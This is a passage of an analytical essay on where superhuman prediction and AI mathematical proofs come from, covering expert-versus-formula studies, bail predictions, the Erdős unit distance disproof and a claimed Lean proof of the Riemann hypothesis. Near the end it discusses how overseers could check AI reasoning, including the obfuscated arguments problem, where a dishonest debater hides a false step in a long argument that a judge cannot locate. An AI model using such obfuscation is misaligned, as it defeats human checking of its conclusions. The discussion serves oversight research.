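| Grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Teachers' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
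| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Random weights beat the judges' own in three studies, came very close in a fourth, and lost clearly in the fifth. This undermines Goldberg's explanation that the judges had good weights but applied them badly. Dawes and Corrigan wrote that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". The judges' contribution was the list of cues and the direction of each one, and almost any steady way of adding those up would have done as well.

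The weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to agree. If $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated cues on the same scale, $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ still correlate 0.80, although each gives double weight to the cue the other plays down. If the cues correlate 0.5 with each other, the two sums correlate 0.93. Adding also lets weak cues support one another. For $m$ cues with an average correlation of $\bar r_y$ with the outcome and $\bar r$ with each other, equal weights give an accuracy of

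$$\frac{m\,\bar r_y}{\sqrt{m + m(m-1)\,\bar r}}$$

Four cues that each correlate 0.3 with the outcome and 0.2 with one another reach 0.47 together.

Fitted weights need a lot of data to do better than equal weights, and Dawes's rule of thumb is 15 or 20 cases per cue. Fitted weights did much better in the psychosis study, which had 78 patients per cue, but equal weights did better in the studies of grades, which had only nine students per cue. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (2026) gives the same reason, that equal weights do better when the error in estimating the weights exceeds the real differences between them. It adds that this doesn't show that weighted sums do better in general when conditions change.

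A weighted sum can predict well even when the true rule is not a weighted sum. In the ellipse experiment, the researchers set each ellipse's value by multiplying pairs of its features (size, shape and shade) and adding the products. An equally weighted sum of the features still correlated 0.97 with those values. A machine that discovered the true rule would raise the correlation by only 0.03, so on data like these it is hard to tell from accuracy alone whether a machine understands how the features interact or just adds them.

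Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and their copies 72%. A reanalysis that first put the ratios on a more suitable scale reversed the result. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone was right 80% of the time, and only nine of the officers did better.

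### Judges and bail

Critics could reasonably say that these studies were small, concerned unimportant decisions, and recorded outcomes for only some of the people. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) is a far larger study of a decision with serious consequences. Judges in New York City decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and under state law they must consider only the defendant's risk of failing to appear in court. The researchers had records of 758,027 such defendants, arrested between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on part of the data to predict failure to appear from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. The judges had this information and also saw the defendant in person.

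Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear, compared with 15.2% of all released defendants. The researchers estimated that courts using the model's rankings could have released as many people with 24.7% fewer failures to appear, or jailed about 42% fewer people without increasing failures.

These estimates depend on a guess, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers assumed they would have behaved like similar defendants whom judges did release. That assumption is too optimistic if judges jail people for good reasons that aren't in the records. The researchers therefore tried the worst case, in which everyone jailed by the most lenient fifth of judges would have failed to appear in court. More than half of the estimated reduction in failures to appear remained.

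They also repeated Goldberg's experiment by training a second model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. In New York, cases go to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth, and had 9.9% fewer failures to appear. The table compares their results with what each model would have achieved by choosing the additional defendants to jail.

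| Who chooses the extra defendants to jail | Fall in failures with 6.6 points more jailing | Extra jailing needed for a 9.9% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 9.9% | 6.6 points |
| Model of the judges | 13.4% | 4.7 points |
| Model of the defendants | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

The copy of the judges achieves half of the possible reduction in jail places and about a third of the possible extra reduction in failures. Pooling many judges' opinions could explain some of this, but copies of individual judges also beat the real ones. Whatever made judges depart from their usual practice in a particular case, such as mood or a defendant's manner in court, made their decisions worse on average. This is good evidence that steadiness is a source of the machine's advantage.

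Most of the rest seems to come from weighting. The main model was a set of decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions. Such trees can pick up combinations of facts. The model's gain over the judges was 25% larger than that of logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. The weighted sum alone therefore achieved about four-fifths of the gain.

The remaining fifth came largely from extreme cases. The two models agreed on only 30.6% of the defendants they placed in the riskiest 1%. Defendants flagged only by the trees failed to appear 54.4% of the time, compared with 40% for those flagged only by the weighted sum. The trees had found combinations of age, charge and record that a sum misses. The figures don't show whether these were combinations of two or three facts, which people could describe in familiar terms, or the combined output of a great many trees,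 which might be too long to state.

Kleinberg and colleagues found smaller gains in records of 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large urban counties, where a model could have cut failures to appear and new arrests by 18.8% without jailing more people. Economists still disagree about how widespread the judges' errors are. In a later study of New York, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct (Courthouse News, *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*). That is a much weaker claim than saying nearly all judges do.

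### Recent comparisons in medicine

In medicine, flexible models still often don't outperform simple ones. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (2025) reviewed models that predict which stroke patients will fail to recover even after doctors reopen the blocked artery. It scored them by how often they gave a higher risk to a patient who had the bad outcome than to one who didn't, where 0.5 is guessing. Regression models averaged 0.83 and machine-learning models 0.81, but the machine-learning scores varied more, from 0.65 to 0.98 compared with 0.78 to 0.87 for regression. According to the review, small samples may have distorted some of the machine-learning results. *Large registries, rare outcomes and neutral/inconclusive machine learning results* (2026), on abdominal surgery, also concludes that machine learning does not consistently beat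 logistic regression in clinical prediction.

Sometimes neither experts nor models can predict well. In *Prognostic predictions in psychosis* (2025), psychiatrists scored 0.58 on the same scale when they predicted whether patients' symptoms would subside, and a machine-learning model scored 0.59. In *A knowledge-based Bayesian network reveals shared prediction errors with physicians* (2026), six neurosurgeons used standardised information about patients who had received radiation treatment to predict how long each would live. A model built on medical knowledge made similar errors. When experts and models fail on the same patients, the most likely reason is that the available information is insufficient.

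In other cases the model outperforms experts by a wide margin. *Machine-Learning Models Outperform Clinicians in Predicting Postnatal Growth Failure* (2026) compared a model with clinicians at predicting which very small newborns would grow too slowly. The model, made of decision trees, scored 79 out of 100. The clinicians' median was 52, and the best of them scored 60. A gap that large could come from better weights, steadier judgement or combinations of facts that clinicians don't use, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Fitting a weighted sum to the same facts, and a second model that imitates the clinicians' answers, would help separate these sources, as in the bail study.

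### Noisy outcomes and cues that experts chose

Most of the outcomes in this literature are hard to predict, which favours simple formulas. Even the best weights in Goldberg's study accounted for only 21% of the variation in diagnoses (0.46 squared). With so much noise, a subtle interaction between two cues is hard to detect and adds little once found. A university dean told Dawes that a correlation of 0.4 was no real improvement on 0.2, because "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes answered that 16% of the variation is better than 4%, and asked why anyone supposed that the rest could be predicted. That is a fair defence of using the formulas, but it doesn't show that weighting would explain a machine's lead in chess or mathematics, where the result follows exactly from the position or the premises and one missed combination can decide the outcome.

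Noise also keeps experts from learning, since a psychologist may wait years to find out whether a prediction was right. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) compared how well people and algorithms predicted which defendants would reoffend. An earlier experiment had found untrained people as accurate as the algorithms, and the 2020 study found the same under similar conditions. On three other datasets the algorithms were more accurate, and their lead was especially large when people were not told immediately after each answer whether they had been right. The algorithms were also more accurate when both they and the people had a richer set of risk factors. Part of what looks like a permanent human weakness may therefore be a lack of practice with feedback.

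More factors do not guarantee a better algorithm. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used for more than a million defendants, draws on over 130 variables. According to *Psychological AI*, it predicts no better than online workers with little or no experience of the task.

The most important limitation is that experts supplied the cues. Psychologists designed the MMPI, doctors decided which features of a biopsy to record, and courts decided what goes into a criminal record. Dawes thought that people are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it, and the comparisons he reviewed gave the experts and the formulas the same coded facts. A formula can weight or combine those facts in new ways, but it can't use a feature that nobody recorded. A program that works from the raw image of a biopsy could find such a feature.

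## Breadth and recombination in mathematical proofs

Weighing familiar ideas more consistently is not enough to prove a theorem, because an argument with a missing step is not a proof. When an AI system finds a proof that people missed, it may have combined known ideas from distant subjects, which fits the better-use view, or it may have formed a new idea. Proofs are good evidence on this question because specialists can read them and trace where each part came from.

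Nine mathematicians did this for Paul Erdős's unit distance problem. OpenAI (2026) describes it as the first prominent open problem, central to its field, that AI solved autonomously. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give $n - 1$ pairs, and a square grid with spacing 1 gives about $2n$. Erdős found a better arrangement and conjectured that no arrangement could give many more pairs. In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved the conjecture.

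### Erdős's grid

Erdős kept the square grid but changed which distance counts as 1. On a grid with spacing 1, a chess knight's move covers a distance of $\sqrt5$ and can go in eight directions. If the grid shrinks until a knight's move has length 1, every point away from the edges has eight neighbours at distance 1 instead of four. Each pair involves two points, so there are about $4n$ pairs. Some longer distances occur in even more directions:

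| Squared distance | Prime factors | Directions | Pairs in a large grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 4 | about $2n$ |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | about $4n$ |
| 65 | 5 × 13 | 16 | about $8n$ |
| 1,105 | 5 × 13 × 17 | 32 | about $16n$ |
| 32,045 | 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 | 64 | about $32n$ |

Each row brings in one more prime that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, and each such prime doubles the number of directions. The reason is easiest to see with the Gaussian integers, the numbers $a + bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. Each one is a point on the grid, $a$ steps across and $b$ steps up, and multiplying two of them multiplies their distances from zero. Here 5 is no longer prime, because $5 = (2+i)(2-i)$, and 13 factors as $(3+2i)(3-2i)$. Multiplying either factor of 5 by either factor of 13 gives a point at distance $\sqrt{65}$ from zero. That point can be turned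 through 0, 1, 2 or 3 right angles without changing its distance, so there are 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 such points.

Each doubling requires a larger increase in the size of the grid than the last. The suitable primes get larger, so the distance grows, and the grid must be much wider than the distance or too many points will lie near an edge. Erdős's arrangement therefore has about $n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$ pairs, for some constant $C$. As $n$ grows, the exponent falls very slowly towards 1. Erdős conjectured that the exponent for the best possible arrangement also falls to 1. The model found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for a fixed $\delta$ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. With that value, $n^{\delta}$ doesn't reach 2 until $n$ has 22 digits, so nobody would have found the improvement by drawing examples.

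### From one number field to a tower of them

The Gaussian integers are the whole numbers of a number field, which is a number system made by adding solutions of polynomial equations to the ordinary fractions. The degree of a field is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers. The degree is two for numbers of the form $a + bi$, and four if $\sqrt2$ is also in the field, because a typical number is then $a + bi + c\sqrt2 + di\sqrt2$. Each number is still a single point in the plane, but in a larger field there are more ways to place points at distance 1 from each other.

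Sawin explains in the remarks by Alon and colleagues why the obvious way to extend Erdős's idea looks hopeless. The extension is to choose one larger field and then use more and more primes, as Erdős did. Whichever field one chooses, the calculation gives the same leading term as Erdős's grid. Someone who tried fields of degree 4, 6 and 8 would therefore see no improvement from one to the next and have no reason to try a long sequence of them.

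OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and let the field grow. In a suitable field of degree $2f$, a prime such as 101 breaks into $f$ pairs of factors, and the two factors in each pair are mirror images. Choosing one from each pair gives $2^f$ combinations from a single prime, whereas the Gaussian integers give only two. The number of points grows exponentially with $f$ too. If there are $n = c^f$ points and a typical point has $u^f$ neighbours at distance 1, then

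$$u^f = (c^f)^{\log u/\log c} = n^{\log u/\log c}$$

The number of neighbours is a fixed power of the number of points, which Erdős thought impossible. For example, with $c$ = 1,000,000 and $u$ = 2, each point would have about $n^{0.05}$ neighbours.

Two effects could cancel this gain. Many combinations of factors don't correspond to an actual number in the field, and the whole numbers of larger fields usually spread out more thinly. The proof needs an infinite tower of fields, each inside the next, in which both effects grow by no more than a fixed factor each time $f$ increases by 1. Golod and Shafarevich proved in 1964 that such towers exist. The simplified proof by Alon and colleagues builds the tower around the six primes from 3 to 17 and takes all the choices from the prime 101. This version raises the exponent above 1 by only about $6 \times 10^{-38}$, but any fixed increase is enough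 to disprove the conjecture.

Most of the other parts were in print as well. The proof uses the pigeonhole principle to turn combinations of factors into actual numbers. The combinations fall into a limited number of classes, so many must share a class, and the ratio of two in the same class is an actual number. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar argument in 2007. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had built towers with stronger properties than the proof needs. Lenstra had used towers of this kind to design error-correcting codes, and others had used them to pack spheres. Those problems already involve many dimensions, so a field of high degree is natural to try, but the unit distance problem is set in a flat plane. Alon and colleagues describe letting the degree grow as a new ingredient.

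Algebraic number theorists can state the whole recipe in a few sentences, as a short combination of concepts they already have. Those concepts were therefore already part of human mathematics, but discrete geometers, who cared most about the problem, did not normally work with them.

### Why nobody had found it

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, listed four conditions that a mathematician would have had to meet to find the construction:

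1. She spends a lot of time on the problem.
2. She seriously tries to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős always believed it.
3. She thinks other number fields promising enough to explore at length.
4. She knows class field theory, the branch of number theory that deals with such towers, well enough to see that existing results will finish the proof.

Bloom thinks that no one had met all four together, and that the model succeeded through superhuman patience and a familiarity with a vast range of techniques.

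Jacob Tsimerman, who knew the number theory, came close. He looked for a counterexample and tried varying the field, but only among fields of limited degree. He also thought of letting the degree grow, which he describes as "a very scary dynamic" that often fails, and there were many other choices to make at the same time, such as how large the primes should be and how many of them must split. He worked on the problem only briefly and made no progress. He thinks AI systems can keep working in difficult territory for longer than mathematicians can without getting overwhelmed. His case suggests that people failed for lack of persistence, since he had thought of the key move and dropped it.

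Melanie Matchett Wood goes further. She believes that the experts who wrote the remarks would have found a counterexample if they had met a month earlier to look for one and had spent as much time on it as they spent studying the model's solution. Nobody had a reason to assemble them. She may well be right, but nobody can test this now, and her hypothetical team starts with an advantage because it has the right specialists and has been told to look for a counterexample when most experts believed there was none. The model made those choices itself, which was part of its achievement.

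Daniel Litt suggests that mathematics is short of attention. People choose a few questions and think about them deeply, while the best autonomous AI results have come from trying entire lists of problems and solving some of them. This method will find the problems that happen to have a short solution in an unexpected subject. Wood cautions that looking only at such successes leaves out all the times AI produced a wrong proof.

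Arul Shankar puts more weight on originality. He describes two changes from Erdős's approach. The first, fixing the primes and varying the field, is familiar in some parts of number theory. The second, using a tower of fields for a problem in a fixed dimension, is much less common. Shankar also read the model's written reasoning. The model spent most of it trying to build a counterexample, moving quickly through many ideas until it reached the crucial one, then working methodically. Early on, it suggested that number fields of enormous degree might be "a source of possible counterexamples". Shankar concludes that current models can have original and ingenious ideas, but he calls this proof very "human".

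Shankar and Wood disagree less than they seem to. Shankar is praising the arrangement of the parts, and Wood is pointing out that the parts were available. Both descriptions fit recombination, because an idea can be original without containing a new concept, just as a chess combination can be brilliant although every move in it is familiar. Gowers reached a similar view by asking how few hints an expert would have needed. After "look for a counterexample", his next hints were to generalize the best known construction and to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. He guessed that the complete list would be fairly short, and that a proof of a related theorem by Larry Guth and Nets Katz would have needed a much longer one.

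Guth and Katz brought new tools into geometry, which mathematicians then used to solve many other problems. The unit distance construction doesn't yet seem to transfer in this way. Sawin tried to adapt it to the questions of how few different distances $n$ points can have between them and how many unit distances are possible in three dimensions, but he found serious obstacles in both. For the first, a prime factor of size 101 would improve the count by only about 1%, far too little to make up for using a larger field. Bloom says mathematicians learned from the result that number theory has more to offer geometry than they suspected, but he notes that it introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

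### Erdős problem 1196

Breadth is a weaker explanation for another AI proof from the spring of 2026, which solved Erdős problem 1196. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15. Each member $a$ has weight $1/(a \log a)$. The question is whether the total weight of a primitive set is at most 1 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as the set's smallest member grows. An OpenAI model proved that it is, with an approach that surprised specialists.

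The route can be described as a random walk that starts at a huge number and repeatedly divides by a prime power. At each number $n$, the walk chooses the divisor $d$ with probability $\Lambda(d)/\log n$, where $\Lambda(d)$ is $\log p$ if $d$ is a power of the prime $p$, and 0 otherwise. From 12, for example, the possible divisors are 2, 4 and 3, and their probabilities add up to 1 because $\log 2 + \log 2 + \log 3 = \log 12$. Each number on the walk divides the one before it, so a walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set, and the chances of visiting each member add up to at most 1. For a large member $a$, that chance is close to $1/(a \log a)$, so the sum of $1/(a \log a)$ over a primitive set of large numbers cannot be much more than 1.

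The function $\Lambda$ is named after Hans von Mangoldt, who used it in the 1890s, and every analytic number theorist knows it. The specialists therefore already had the tool but had started from somewhere else, and the model did not import it from a subject they had never studied. The proof contains nothing unfamiliar, but it doesn't show how the model came to try this approach. The model may have tried a great many approaches, or it may have had a better sense than the specialists of which ones were promising. That sense could depend on distinctions between problems that nobody has put into words, and those distinctions would not appear in the finished proof.

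### The debate over new theory

In August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Rafi argued in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* that AI had so far produced two kinds of mathematical results. Some were counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove, such as the one that disproved the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. Others applied known techniques to problems where experts had not thought of using them. Schneier and Rafi's example was the unit distance result. They wrote that none of the results had required an extensive new theory and that they had not seen AI develop "a substantial new conceptual framework" to solve a problem. They expected this to change sooner rather than later. Bradford asked in a reply what would happen if it did.

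Schneier and Rafi set a high standard, since most human mathematicians never create a conceptual framework either. The absence of one from a few months of AI results therefore doesn't show much about the limits of AI. It also doesn't show that the models used no new concepts, because a single useful definition can be a new concept while being much less than a framework. Still, their description of the individual results agrees with Bloom and Wood's account of the unit distance proof.

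Later results provide a test, but the largest batch, which OpenAI released in October 2026, is hard to use. *This is normal bad work* (Huiberts, 2026) counts 372 results across 719 documents. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) gives 706, perhaps because Williams counted differently. Most of the results came from a single prompt, according to a *Quanta Magazine* article summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

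Huiberts's main complaint is that OpenAI did not attribute ideas properly. She holds that anyone who proves a theorem must at least explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. She also writes that some of the papers contain errors serious enough to justify retraction. Without proper attribution, a reader can't tell a new definition from an old one under a different name. Specialists in each subject would have to go through hundreds of papers to separate the two, which could take years.

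In May, Gowers had a different test in mind, which was whether AI could prove a major conjecture rather than disprove one. He could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but he thought a proof would need a major new idea. When he first heard about the unit distance result, he misunderstood and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished, and was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof. Six months later, AI helped to prove a far more famous conjecture.

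### How the Riemann hypothesis fell

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. There are 78,498 primes below a million. A standard smooth formula predicts about 78,628, which is 130 too many. The hypothesis implies that this kind of error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to. For a million, that square root is 1,000. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. He proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the function equals zero lies on the line where the real part is ½.

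Williams quotes a March 2026 interview in which the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize such problems because a solution would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. Only a new type of mathematics would support the new-concept view, because connecting separate areas is recombination.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that volunteers counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and found no explanatory comments. The communities that maintain Lean and the Mathlib library confirmed the proof on 21 November. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification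 files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that independently written checking programs also accepted it.

The strategy descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov developed to prove a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields. Finite fields are number systems with only finitely many elements, and the aim there is to show that an equation doesn't have too many solutions. Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and not just once but many times over. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts ten times there can be at most 100 solutions. With $N$ solutions, degree $D$ and $m$ repeats,

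$$mN \le D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \le D/m$$

Nobody knew how to do the same for ordinary whole numbers, where it isn't clear what a repeated zero would mean. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating the repeats with a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is an established way of turning a highly symmetrical function of one kind into a function of another kind. The length of the chain grows like the square root of the length of the sum over primes that the proof has to control.

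*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki, describes how the rest fits together. The chains, along with several other tools from modern number theory, show that certain sums over primes stay below about $x^{1/2}$ throughout ranges from $Y$ to $Y^{3/2}$, for arbitrarily large $Y$. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the line, these sums would have to exceed that bound, so there is no such zero. A symmetry of the function pairs every zero to the left of the line with one to the right, so there are none on the left either. These last two steps are well understood, and all the difficulty lies in bounding the sums.

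Much of this resembles the unit distance proof. In both, the ingredients already existed, and the decisive step lets the size of a known construction grow without limit, the degree of a field in one case and the length of a chain in the other. But this proof draws on a far wider range of mathematics. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta* that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and Tao's first impression was that it uses much of the Langlands program, a network of conjectures and theorems that links number theory to the study of symmetry. No one person knows all of that mathematics well, and Alpöge says that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

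*刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports an analysis of the code which found that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of it. The rest builds the tools, many of them established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. The same gap in the library inflated Das and Banerjee's measure of surprise. But 6.6% of 17 million lines is still more than a million lines, which leaves plenty of room for new definitions. Four days after the announcement, Williams wrote that the proof was too long, broad and rough to tell whether it contained ideas that would be useful elsewhere. Work by the company Axiom is an early sign that it does. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that within ten days Axiom had extended the method to whole families of number fields, assuming three published theorems hold.

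It is also unclear how much credit the AI deserves. The *Quanta* article contrasts Alpöge's repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's single prompts. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) wonders how much of Alpöge's success comes from skill in directing AI and how much from access to better models and more computing power. Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. If an expert chose the direction and the model supplied sustained effort and broad knowledge, the result is weaker evidence that the model had concepts of its own. Alpöge also says that the chain of theta lifts was Claude's idea, which counts against that reading, although the idea is again a new use for a known tool.

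### What makes a proof long

Every step of the Lean proof is expressible in the strictest sense, since a computer has reduced it to the axioms of mathematics. Yet Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in computer-checked mathematics, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted by McBurnett). In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a result that gives people no understanding should not count as a proof. Their objection is about the word "proof", and the Lean code establishes that the hypothesis is true either way. It remains an open question whether the code's length hides ideas that people lack.

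Alpöge said at first that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. He later called that figure a joke, and another estimate is 60,000 pages. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published two complete rewrites of the proof:

| Version | Lines of code | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Original | about 17.4 million | about 175,000 |
| Readable rewrite | about 300,000 | 801 |
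| Compact rewrite | about 76,000 | 792 |

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the compact rewrite proves exactly the same theorems as the original. Jay estimates that the rewrite corresponds to fewer than 1,300 written pages, using Alpöge's figure for the length of the original. If the original is instead taken to be 60,000 pages, the same calculation gives about 310.

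Definitions save the most space when they build on one another. Suppose that each of 20 definitions takes one line and uses the previous one twice. Writing the last one out in the original terms takes $2^{20}$ copies of the first idea, or more than a million. Logicians have proved that removing the intermediate lemmas from a proof can have an even stronger effect, lengthening it faster than any exponential. A very long proof in familiar terms may therefore be a short proof written without the concepts that organise it.

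The unit distance problem contains a small example. People who know nothing of Gaussian integers can still multiply sums of two squares, with the help of an identity:

$$(a^2+b^2)(c^2+d^2) = (ac-bd)^2 + (ad+bc)^2$$

They could use the identity repeatedly to find every direction in the table of distances, and each line of their work would be correct. Someone who knows that multiplying two Gaussian integers multiplies their distances from zero sees at once why the identity holds and why each new prime doubles the count. This concept replaces many separate calculations with a single reason, though it adds no new truths about whole numbers.

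Shortening a proof doesn't always involve a new concept, however. If a program proves the same lemma separately for a thousand cases, an editor can prove it once and delete the rest without learning anything new. Something like this may explain much of the reduction in the Riemann proof. Volunteers who used automatic tools to remove unused code could cut at most about 8%, so the proof depended on most of its 17 million lines. The rewriters cut more than 99% of them within days, which suggests that they found shorter ways to reach the same intermediate results. Specialists will have to compare the two versions to find out whether the rewriters also needed definitions that number theorists had never seen.

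Three checks would help them decide. They could write a definition out in full wherever the compact proof uses it, and see how much longer the proof becomes. They could ask number theorists whether the concept already exists under another name. And they could see whether it shortens proofs of other theorems, which is Cao and Yang's condition for a concept to be worth adding. A definition that passes all three would be good evidence for the new-concept view, but one that shortens only this proof might just be a convenient label for a complicated step.

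The length of the original proof also supports the better-use view. If Claude had known a concept that makes the Riemann hypothesis simple, it would presumably have used it and written a short proof. Instead it wrote millions of lines, which suggests that a large amount of work made up for a missing concept, much as a chess program's search makes up for a crude evaluation. Alpöge similarly thinks the real lesson is that mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and that any real difficulty is a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment" (again in McBurnett's quotation). Claude may also have lacked the right concepts when it wrote this proof.

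The proof can show that familiar concepts are enough to state the argument, but not that they were enough to find it, because a formal proof records the steps and not the reasons for choosing them. Claude must have rejected a huge number of possible steps, and the distinctions it used to do so are somewhere in its network, but the Lean code doesn't record them.

### From the first proof to the right one

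Tao thinks mathematicians should now give less credit for being first to prove something and more for what he calls digestion, which means explaining a result, checking it and fitting it into the rest of mathematics. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, his public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, he says the most valuable stage comes when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results that appeared on 20 November by how well digested they were. He put a readable proof about fluid flow first and the result on the Riemann hypothesis last.

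By digesting a first proof, mathematicians can learn whether it was long because its idea was difficult or because its author took a roundabout route. For the unit distance problem, this took days. The model's proof used many primes at once, so it had to balance delicately how many primes split against how thinly the numbers in the field spread out. After reading it, Sawin noticed that one prime was enough, which made the balancing unnecessary. The complete argument now takes a few pages and can be followed by readers who have taken a first graduate course in algebraic number theory. Sawin simplified the proof in familiar terms, which confirms that the original had no unfamiliar concept at its core.

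The Riemann proof is at a much earlier stage. Rubinstein has produced a 265-page guide with the help of three AI models. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. He later added a 45-page outline of the shortened proof, and Jimmie Adriazola wrote a 73-page account that states precisely which steps it assumes. These documents outline the argument but do not replace it. Still, if thirteen classical statements are enough for the hardest part, at least the outline of the proof is in terms that number theorists can read. Any unfamiliar concept is most likely to be in the proofs of those statements.

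### Whether hard thinking splits into easy steps

The factored cognition hypothesis, if true, could support the view that superhuman performance comes from better use of familiar concepts. Ought, a research organisation founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller, studied whether people can break difficult thinking into small tasks, each of which someone could do while knowing little about the rest. If they can, people can check any conclusion a superhuman system reaches piece by piece, in terms they understand.

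A Lean proof is about as favourable a case for the hypothesis as one could find. One independent checker used fixed rules to test each of the 1,484,729 declarations (definitions, theorems and other items) on which the original Riemann theorems depend. The hypothesis holds up very well for checking the proof, but so far it fails for understanding it. A person could follow any single step and still have no idea why the primes behave as they do, because the explanation lies in how the steps are organised.

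Checking can also fail outside formal mathematics. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, which they had encountered in experiments with debate. One debater defends a false conclusion with a long argument whose steps all look plausible. The opponent is sure that some step is wrong but can't say which. If only one of 1,000 steps is false and the judge has time to check 20, the judge has a 2% chance of finding it. The judge can't just side with the opponent, because a dishonest opponent would make the same complaint about a sound argument.

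A quick test can prove that a 600-digit number is not prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose someone claims the number is prime and splits the claim into a million smaller ones, each stating that there is no factor in a certain range. Anyone who has run the test knows that at least one of these statements is false, but if the factors are hard enough to find, nobody can identify a false one. Schoolchildren learn every concept involved, so the difficulty doesn't come from unfamiliar concepts, and requiring AI systems to reason only in familiar ones would not remove it.

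Lean avoids the problem because a computer checks every step instead of a sample. For example, on the day of Alpöge's announcement, a colleague released a 940-page draft of an attempted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their AI coding agents translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rests on one step that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. A reader who sampled a few pages could easily have missed that step.

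Even then, the argument a person reads may differ from the one the computer checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found this with OpenAI's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. As Torres summarises their paper, the Lean proof that came with the result does not correspond to the written one, so the successful check is little evidence that the written argument is correct. Medicine and politics have no equivalent of Lean, and most steps in their arguments are only probable. If each of 1,000 independent steps is 99.9% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is only about 37%.

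## What game-playing networks know that players did not

Researchers can examine a game-playing network while it is choosing a move, whereas a finished proof doesn't record how its author chose each step. AlphaZero is especially useful to study because it never saw a human game, so it must have learned any human concepts in its network by playing chess.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues probed the network for 93 scores from the evaluation code of an older version of Stockfish and for 116 concepts that they programmed themselves. These ranged from simple ones, such as having both bishops, to elaborate ones, such as king safety or mobility (how freely the pieces can move). Using positions from 100,000 human games, the researchers trained a separate probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 main layers. They repeated this with copies of the network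 saved at many points in its million steps of training. Because the probes were simple, a good prediction had to reflect what the network had computed, not additional computation by the probe.

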